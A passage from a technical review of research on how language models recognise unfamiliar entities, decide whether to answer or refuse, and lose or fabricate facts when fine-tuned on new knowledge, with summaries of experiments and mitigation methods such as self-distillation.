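Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unfamiliarity feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the familiarity feature reduced them slightly. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the familiarity feature was strengthened. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

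Ferrando and colleagues found that the pretrained model already had these features before fine-tuning taught it to decline such questions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal.

The unfamiliarity feature may interfere with recall as well as indicate that knowledge is missing. Some parts of the model retrieve facts by attending to the entity's name, and strengthening the feature reduced that attention even for known entities. The model might therefore refuse partly because strengthening the feature prevents it from recalling the fact. The changes made to the activations were also large, at about twice the activations' normal size, so they don't show how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

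The experiment by Ferrando and colleagues shows that name recognition affects refusal. It does not show that this recognition is specific to one model, since "Michael Joordan" would be unusual input for any model. The cross-model control by Ashuach and colleagues shows that some information is specific to one model, without showing that the model uses it.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

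In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in more detail in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of the model out of 30 million features, mapped which features influenced which others, and tested the resulting explanations by changing the original model.

When Haiku continues a text about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it gives his sport as pickleball. When a user asks which sport he plays, its reply is an apology that it can't find a record of him. The user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features, and the researchers think any question in this format does so. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen the "can't answer" group.

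A question about Michael Jordan instead activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default and answers only when something in the question is familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

The researchers tested this by strengthening and weakening the features:

| Question | Change | Result |
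|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken known-answer features | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen unfamiliar-name features | Doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen known-answer features | Fabricates an answer |
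| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken known-answer features | Eventually refuses |

The third result doesn't fit the simple account that unfamiliar-name features help cause the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, so they suspect they found only part of the mechanism. Their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The experiment shows that this mechanism can operate in Haiku, but not how many of Haiku's refusals or fabrications it explains.

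### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

The two questions about papers show how this mechanism could produce a confident fabrication. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write.

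Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the same known-answer features as Michael Jordan's. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this turned off the model's refusal, even though it didn't know any of Karpathy's papers. Once the model had begun to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess. The same effect of a familiar name on refusal would also help explain why obscure facts about real subjects were the hardest questions for the models that Şenol and colleagues tested.

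To avoid this error, a model would need a signal about the particular fact, not just the name. Ferrando and colleagues found one candidate, a feature in the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its activation at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also activates on text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

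Some errors may be harder to detect from internal signals. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. If the model has learned a false association, its activations can look like those for a correct answer. In one test, models were trained to refuse questions where their errors had no link to learned associations. This training barely carried over to questions where the errors were linked to such associations, and the refusal rate there fell to 28%.

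How often a model fabricates an answer about an unfamiliar name also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on invented subjects and 15 types of question, such as which constellation the made-up star Bolo-03459 belongs to. Models fabricated more often when a simple linear formula could turn their representation of a subject into their representation of the answer, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. A plausible reason is that such a formula produces an answer for any name, including one the model has never seen. Name recognition alone can't explain these differences, since every subject was unknown.

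### Evidence from newer models

Work on newer models has mostly tested related ideas rather than repeating the experiments on names. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) comes close to repeating them. Its probes reliably separated known from unknown entities and could also predict how specific the model's next words would be. Yet the models strongly preferred specific completions whether or not they knew the entity, even though a vaguer completion would have been true. So a model can have the signal without using it to avoid a fabrication.

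Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer in ten models from five families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They measured each model's preference before it wrote anything, by taking the highest score $z$ for a token that begins an answer and subtracting the highest score for one that begins an abstention:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

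The model tends to answer when the difference $\Delta$ is positive. $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers then scaled the model's components up and down to see which affected whether the model answered. Earlier components tended to push it toward answering, and later ones pushed it toward abstaining but were often too weak to reverse the decision.

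The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the default refusal in Haiku. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text lacked the answer. Recognising a name helps little with either kind. Their results confirm that a model can contain signs that a question is unanswerable and still answer it, but they don't show whether familiar names suppress refusal in the models they studied.

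A model could also use a signal to decide whether to answer but be unable to report that signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various entities, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the familiarity feature increased this leaning only slightly.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can report on their internal states. Lindsey added the activations for a concept to a model's own activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, so their reports can depend on their internal states, though unreliably. The experiment didn't involve factual knowledge, so it can't show whether a stated confidence of 80% depends on a signal like name recognition.

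### Whether this explains weak transfer

Name recognition would explain a good deal about where predictors transfer. A signal that works for players, films, cities and songs should help with most factual questions about a named subject. The trivia-trained probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fits this explanation. It ranked questions about birth years and cities about as well as trivia, but was close to chance on maths word problems, where recognising a name does not help the model find the answer.

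Name recognition doesn't explain the loss of performance on new question formats, since a name is just as familiar in a multiple-choice question as in an open one. It also doesn't show how often the model will be right on a new subject, so a predictor that relies on it can give wrong probabilities even when it ranks the questions well.

The link between name recognition and transfer is still an inference. Researchers could test it directly by removing the familiarity and unfamiliarity features from a model's activations, then measuring how well a trivia-trained probe ranks questions about cities and birth years. If the probe no longer outperformed a text-only predictor, name recognition would be the likely source of its advantage; otherwise, the probe would have to be using something else, perhaps a signal about the particular fact.

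## Controlled experiments that teach a model facts it did not know

Fine-tuning can change what a model knows, unlike probes and trained predictors. Gao, Goldberg and Schulman expected fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to teach a model to make things up. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether learning new facts makes a model worse at questions it could already answer, and found that it does, though mostly after long training.

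### Sorting facts by how reliably the model recalls them

The experiment used EntityQuestions, a set of short questions made from facts in the online database Wikidata. Each fact links a subject to an answer through a relation, such as a person's birthplace, and all questions about one relation have the same wording except for the subject. The model was the pretrained version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes.

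To find out what the model already knew, the researchers put every question to it in ten different prompts. Each prompt opened with four solved questions about the same relation, picked at random, to show the model the format. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. That makes 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

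| Category | Greedy answers right (of 10) | Sampled answers right (of 160) | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least one | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
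| Unknown | None | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

For Toledo District in Belize, the model's greedy answers included Punta Gorda and Belmopan, the national capital. For Scott McGrew, they included "film director" and "actor", while "journalist" appeared only in the sampled answers.

The sorting is approximate. If the model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer in each of 160 independent samples, it will miss every time with probability 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%, and the fact will then probably be classed as Unknown. The researchers also counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. When they checked 100 answers that had failed to match, ten were paraphrases or differed from the reference only in how specific they were.

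Still, few of the Unknown facts seem to have been hidden knowledge. In the runs trained on one category or the natural mix, no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. The researchers also tried labelling a fact unknown when P(True) for its correct answer was low. When this method labelled a similar share of the facts unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer many more of them, so repeated sampling was better at identifying facts the model did not know.

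### Varying the share of new facts

Every version of the fine-tuning dataset had 6,142 questions and covered the same 12 relations. The researchers varied the share of Unknown examples from 0% to 100%. They trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the dataset, by which point it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its accuracy at the epoch where it scored highest on a separate development set, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. Ending training there is called early stopping.

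Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, and it fell further with longer training. Because the datasets were all the same size, those with more Unknown examples also had fewer Known ones, which could itself have lowered accuracy. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the Unknown examples from each dataset and trained new models on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained without Unknown examples were more accurate, and their lead was proportional to the share of examples removed.

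The harm comes late because the model learns Unknown examples slowly. At early stopping, it reproduced most of the Known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After that, its accuracy on other questions dropped as it learned to reproduce more of the Unknown answers. When half the training examples were Known and half Unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

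### Which facts the model lost

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time, and on a dataset with the natural mix of all four. The table gives accuracy at early stopping, then after 50 epochs:

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
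| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

Performance declined most in the model trained only on Unknown examples. The pretrained model had answered every HighlyKnown question correctly in all ten prompts. After 50 epochs on new facts, the fine-tuned model got 44% of those questions wrong.

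The test set had 10,481 questions, including 2,464 HighlyKnown and 2,699 MaybeKnown ones. Between early stopping and the end of training, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. That works out to about 980 right answers lost on HighlyKnown questions and 440 on MaybeKnown questions, partly offset by about 200 gained in the other two categories. The overall drop therefore consists of lost facts, and it slightly understates how many were lost.

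Training on WeaklyKnown examples did similar but milder damage, so the problem isn't confined to facts the model has never produced. The damage again came with longer training, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.0% to 73.5%.

MaybeKnown examples were the most useful for training. Using them instead of HighlyKnown examples raised early-stopping accuracy on MaybeKnown questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown questions. A developer who kept only the facts a model knows best would miss this gain. The natural mix did equally well at early stopping, presumably because it contains MaybeKnown examples, but its accuracy fell more with further training.

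### The fitted line

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a line fitted to the accuracy of all the mixed-dataset models after each epoch:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples in the dataset, and $N_{\text{Kn}}$ and $N_{\text{Unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted so far. Accuracy is in percent.

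For the half-and-half dataset, the line gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.6% at early stopping, if the model has by then fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones. After 50 epochs it has fitted all the examples, and the line gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4%. The predicted drop of 4.2 points matches the measured drop from 43.0% to 38.8%, but both predicted levels are about 2.4 points too low.

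The match in the size of the drop is partly luck. At early stopping, the model had actually fitted most of the Known examples and a few of the Unknown ones. If those shares were 90% and 10%, the line would start at 39.8% and drop by only 3.4 points. For the dataset with only Unknown examples, the line predicts a drop of at most 8.3 points, but the measured drop was 11.7. The line gives the direction and rough size of the effect, but not the exact accuracy of a particular model.

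The linear fit accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but many of the data points come from successive epochs of the same training runs, and a model that has fitted more Unknown examples has usually also trained for longer. The fit therefore can't separate the effect of new facts from the effect of longer training. Better evidence that new facts do the harm comes from the models trained on datasets with the Unknown examples removed, which also trained for 50 epochs and lost very little accuracy.

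### Questions about relations absent from training

A model that learns new birthplaces might forget only other birthplaces. To test whether forgetting extends to other kinds of facts, Gekhman and colleagues set aside seven relations that appeared nowhere in the training data, such as who founded an organisation and who wrote a book. They had first excluded five others that were too similar to the training relations. For example, "Where did this person die?" may draw on the same knowledge as "Where was this person born?"

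Accuracy on the seven new relations also fell by up to 6 points as the models fitted Unknown examples, compared with up to 14 points on the relations in the training data. In the linear fit to these results, the Unknown coefficient is −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the training relations. So learning where some places are can make a model worse at naming founders.

Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. The result could also mean that new facts disrupt the storage or recall of old ones, and later experiments have tried to distinguish between the two explanations.

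### What the accuracy figures leave open

The study measured accuracy but recorded neither the model's stated confidence nor the probabilities of its answers, so it can't show whether the model became more confident. A model that has forgotten who founded Science of Mind could give the wrong name with more or less confidence than before, and its accuracy score would be the same.

Nor could the study detect a greater willingness to guess. The model trained on the half-and-half dataset answered 100% of the test questions, both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. Its training data contained no examples of declining, so there was no caution to lose. (In a separate run, the researchers relabelled the Unknown examples "I don't know".)

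The other limits concern how far the result generalises. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on answers a few words long. They updated all of its parameters, while many developers update only a small set. They also left out the other tasks usually mixed with factual questions in fine-tuning data, because these might have added new facts they couldn't count. The pattern did hold when they made the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, ten times larger or smaller.

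### Repeating the test on open models

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on three open models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations, and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts, so every error was on a fact the model could reliably recall before this training.

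The smallest model's accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. The same model ended at 96% when trained without the Unknown examples. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the Unknown examples and 95–97% without them. The decline stopped once the models had finished learning the new facts, which fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that the harm depends on how many new facts a model has fitted.

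The models lost more accuracy on facts they had known less well. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions dropped from about 64% to 43% for the smallest model, from 68% to 49% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and from 63% to 45% for Llama. A test restricted to HighlyKnown facts therefore underestimates the loss.

The results differed for WeaklyKnown facts. The smallest model got about 15–17% of them right before fine-tuning, about 14% after training on the mixture, and 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their model got 9.0% of WeaklyKnown questions right at early stopping when trained on HighlyKnown examples, against 14.1% when trained on the natural mix. Fine-tuning only on well-known facts protects other well-known facts but apparently lowers accuracy on those the model can barely recall.

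### Invented people

Both of these studies had to estimate what the models knew, whereas Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled it in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university subject and university. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, reworded up to 50 times each, so that the model could learn those facts. They left the other 1,000 biographies out of its training.

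Next they fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of the people it had read about, and kept the other 1,000 for testing. In four further runs, they replaced the questions about one attribute, such as birth year, with questions about people the model had never seen. The questions about the other three attributes stayed the same.

Replacing the birth-year questions cut accuracy on the test people's birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%. Averaged over the four attributes, accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by more than half. The researchers repeated the test on other models and measured each drop as a share of the original accuracy:

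| Model | Epochs | Replaced attribute | Other attributes | Real facts from EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | −50% | −1% | −11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | −54% | −3% | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | −81% | −2% | −13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | −74% | −3% | −10% |

The effect therefore isn't limited to small models. The table doesn't show that the effect is worse in larger models, because the two largest were trained for fewer epochs and at a lower learning rate. The other attributes probably held up well because the training data still contained known examples of each. It contained no such examples for the real facts, which degraded more.

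The new facts probably did less damage than these drops suggest. The original model had been trained to answer birth-year questions from memory, while the comparison model had been trained only on birth years it couldn't know. Some of the difference may come from this missing training in recall. A third model, trained on no birth-year questions, would help separate the two causes.

Dang and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the birth-year questions with ones about unknown people. When they kept the rest, accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply as unknown people became the majority. When they deleted the rest, accuracy was already very low with 5% or 10% replaced. They conclude that a question type made up entirely of new facts is especially harmful, even if it is a small part of the data. That may be right, but here too, deleting the known questions took away the model's practice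 on facts it knew. The steep decline when the known questions were kept suggests that the straight line from PaLM 2-S won't fit every dataset.

The experiment also makes early stopping look less safe. One epoch cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the replaced attribute by 52%, whereas Unknown examples did PaLM 2-S little harm in the first 5 to 10 epochs. The studies differ in many ways that could explain this. PaLM 2-S usually had known examples of every relation to learn from, and Qwen had learned the invented biographies recently, which might have made them easier to disrupt. Dang and colleagues did find a smaller drop of 37% when they replaced the invented people with real facts from EntityQuestions and trained for three epochs.

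### Instruction data and longer answers

Developers often fine-tune a model on instructions and full-length responses, with facts scattered among advice, explanations and code. They rarely use thousands of one-line trivia questions.

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Its accuracy on a held-out set of facts ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any of their Alpaca runs, but only 2.6 points below where it started, because fine-tuning raised accuracy before lowering it. They didn't train a version without the new facts, so the result shows that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model lose some facts, but not that the new facts were responsible.

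Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, varied the new facts in long responses. They took answers that volunteers had written for the Open Assistant project and used another language model to split them into individual claims. To test whether Qwen 3 4B knew a claim, they asked it five questions about the claim, twice each. They counted the claim as known if at least two of the questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

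They then made three training sets from the same prompts, in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known to the model. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below follow from the published percentages:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
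|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,490 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,540 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,730 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims made far fewer false claims, but it declined 43% of the requests. The biographies it wrote averaged 9.4 supported and 8.7 unsupported claims, compared with 8.8 and 13.4 for the model trained on the even mixture. Some of that improvement may come from declining to write about the most obscure people. In a second test, on about 500 entities of many kinds, 84.7% of claims were supported when the model was trained only on known claims, 78.7% when half the training claims were known, and 79.0% when none were.

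On both tests, the supported share was almost the same whether half or none of the training claims were known, so the harm didn't grow steadily with the proportion of new facts as it had for PaLM 2-S. But the training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown one, and Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model and one dataset.

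Their result also concerns a different error from the one in the short-answer experiments. They didn't check which facts about the 500 people the model knew beforehand, so an unsupported claim could mean that the model had forgotten a fact or that it had made one up. Most of the unsupported claims were probably made up, because many of the people are obscure. The large change in refusals also suggests this, since all three models had seen the same number of refusals in training and differed mainly in how often they had practised stating things they didn't know.

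## Experiments on why learning new facts damages old ones

Models lose old facts as they learn new ones during fine-tuning, but accuracy figures alone don't show why. Kaplan and colleagues test three possible explanations, which this section calls habit, capacity and interference.

The habit explanation is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for, and the model then does this even on questions it could have answered properly. This extends the imitation argument from fabrications to lost facts. The capacity explanation is that a model can store only a limited number of facts, so new ones replace old ones. The interference explanation is that a model stores many facts in the same parameters, so an update that records one fact also changes what the model recalls about similar subjects.

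In the comparison between training mixtures, the models lost far more old facts when their training data included new ones, which shows that the new facts cause the damage, rather than fine-tuning as such. All three explanations predict this result, so the comparison doesn't show which one is right.

### Invented cities and arbitrary codes

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught their smallest model which countries some invented places are in. In one version, the places had city-like names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". Both versions used the same question wording, with real countries picked at random as the answers. The researchers then tested the model on real places whose countries it had previously identified correctly.

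The model learned all the invented places in every run. Its accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak when it learned a million places with city-like names, but no more than 4 points when the places had codes for names, however many there were. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or with codes made little difference. A million city-like names still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million coded places lowered it by about 4.

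They also made intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's activations for each kind of name resembled those for real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 places of each kind:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost on real places |
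|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are strong evidence that the model wasn't running out of storage capacity, but the experiment probably stayed far below the model's limit. Picking one of about 200 countries takes just under 8 bits of information, so the answers for a million places come to about 8 million bits, and this model has 1.5 billion parameters. Capacity could still matter for a much smaller model or a much larger number of new facts.

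The evidence against a habit of guessing is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues point out that codes and city-like names give a model the same practice at answering without knowledge, so a general habit of guessing should do equal harm with either. The unequal harm rules out a habit that applies to every question. A model could still learn a narrower habit, such as picking some country whenever it sees a city-like name, and this would also affect real cities more when the invented names resembled them more closely. The wrong answers could help to distinguish interference from this narrower habit. If interference is responsible, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries of the invented places most similar to it, whereas a habit of guessing should produce no such link.

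Changes inside the model support interference as the explanation. In every run, the activations for real places moved by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. They moved no further when the new places had codes, but moved by about 11% when the new places had city-like names. The real places also shifted relative to one another, which would be expected if each new fact mainly disturbed its neighbours.

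### How similarity could cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified picture of a model's memory, called an associative memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and each possible answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. A single matrix $W$ holds all the facts, and multiplying it by a subject's key gives a score for every answer:

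$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top},\qquad s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. The keys of similar subjects overlap, so each fact about one subject also affects the answer scores for the others. If all the keys were at right angles to one another, the facts wouldn't affect each other.

Fine-tuning writes to the same matrix. One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ adds

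$$\Delta W_j=\eta\,(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. If the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, the step raises the score of Greece and lowers the scores of the model's current guesses. For an old subject $x_h$, such as Milan, the scores change by

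$$\Delta s_y(x_h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\times\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The first factor depends only on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 1 in the scores for Milan, and learning about Bergadena moves Bergadena's scores by 2 towards Greece. With an overlap of 0.7, Milan's scores move by 1.4, and the model puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, they move by only 0.2, and the model still answers Italy.

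When a model learns many new facts, their pushes towards different countries partly cancel and leave a random disturbance. Its size depends on the squared overlaps of all the new keys with the old one, which add up to $S_h$:

$$S_h=\sum_j\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle^2,\qquad \text{disturbance}\;\propto\;\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{S_h}{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys. The model is more likely to forget an old fact when the disturbance is large compared with the fact's margin, which is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning. Teaching the model a hundred times as many new facts makes the disturbance ten times larger. The model forgets facts with small margins first, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

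The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the experiment reuses the same countries. It also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but the activations for real places clearly moved. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting they cause.

Putting the measured similarities straight into the formula gets even that ordering wrong. A million codes with an average similarity of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 202,500. Ten thousand city-like names can't give more than 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the codes, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. A likely reason is that much of the measured similarity is common to every place in the experiment. Pushes through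 this common part should largely cancel when the answers are spread evenly over countries, so only the remaining similarity would matter.

### Freezing some of the parameters

If learning new facts damages old ones, developers can avoid the damage by stopping the model from learning new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried this by updating some parameters and freezing the rest. They compared attention layers, which carry information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

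| Parameters updated | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers, output part | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward layers, input part | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward layers, all | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |

If only the attention layers are trained, the model keeps its old facts but learns almost none of the new ones. Developers who only want to teach a format or style may not mind this. The model still got 94.6% of the known training questions right, compared with 99.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's appendix claims that updating the whole attention block isn't enough to prevent forgetting, which contradicts these results.

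### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets a model learn the new facts while keeping most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on the mixture of known and new facts, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

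$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the target answers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token differ from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers compared this method with several that restrict changes to the parameters instead, each at its best setting:

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
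|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinks parameters towards zero) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier parameters | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| The same, weighted by each parameter's importance | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added parameters) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on other known facts had peaked at about 93%, so self-distillation reduced the drop from 15 percentage points to about 2. It also lowered the share of new facts learned by 1.2 points and required extra computation to run the frozen copy. A stronger penalty protected old facts better but made the model take many more epochs to learn the new ones. The importance-weighted method could also reach 86.9% on old facts, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

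On the two larger models, self-distillation kept accuracy on well-known facts at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning. For the smallest model, it also raised final accuracy on MaybeKnown facts from 43% to 58%. It didn't help with WeaklyKnown facts, where both methods ended at about 13–14%.

In the experiment with 10,000 city-like names, the penalty still limited the loss to about 3 points even when it covered only the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probability. Applying it to 76 random tokens instead left the loss at about 10 points, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty therefore seems to work by protecting the order of the plausible answers. This fits the associative-memory account, in which a model loses a fact when a rival answer becomes more likely than the correct one. It isn't decisive, because limiting changes to a model's outputs should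 also slow the growth of a guessing habit.

Both remedies also reduced forgetting on the Alpaca instruction data. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below when only the attention layers changed. A language model judge rated responses better than the reference responses 50.5% of the time for ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training. These tests used only 229 factual questions and 200 instructions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

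### Facts the model has seen but stores poorly

Fine-tuning on facts that appeared only rarely in pretraining can also do harm. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, built a simulation in which a small model was pretrained on every fact, but some subjects appeared far more often than others. Fine-tuning on the most common subjects gave accuracy about 10% better than fine-tuning on the rarest ones. This gap appeared even when the model could recall every fact in its pretraining format, and it narrowed with more pretraining.

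They attribute this to the model taking a shortcut. When asked for someone's occupation, a model can recall what it has stored about that person, or it can give a common occupation such as "actor" regardless of the name. If it has stored the person poorly, recall contributes little to the right answer, so training strengthens the shortcut. The model may then use the shortcut even for people it has stored well.

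Ghosal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a one-layer transformer. Its output combines what it associates with the subject and with the type of question, weighted by how much attention each receives. They define a fact's salience $S$ as how strongly the subject alone points to the right answer. The model can get the fact wrong once its attention to the subject falls to $c/S$ or below, for some constant $c$. If $c$ is 0.1, the model can get a fact with a salience of 1 wrong when attention to the subject drops to 10%, and a fact with a salience of 0.25 wrong at 40%. The parameters that store the fact don't change, so the fact is still in the model even when the answer is wrong.

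The researchers then tested Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Training on the better-known half of the data beat training on the lesser-known half by 7% on the MMLU exam, 6% on the trivia set PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions. On MMLU, training on the best-known 30% beat training on all the data by up to 2.5%.

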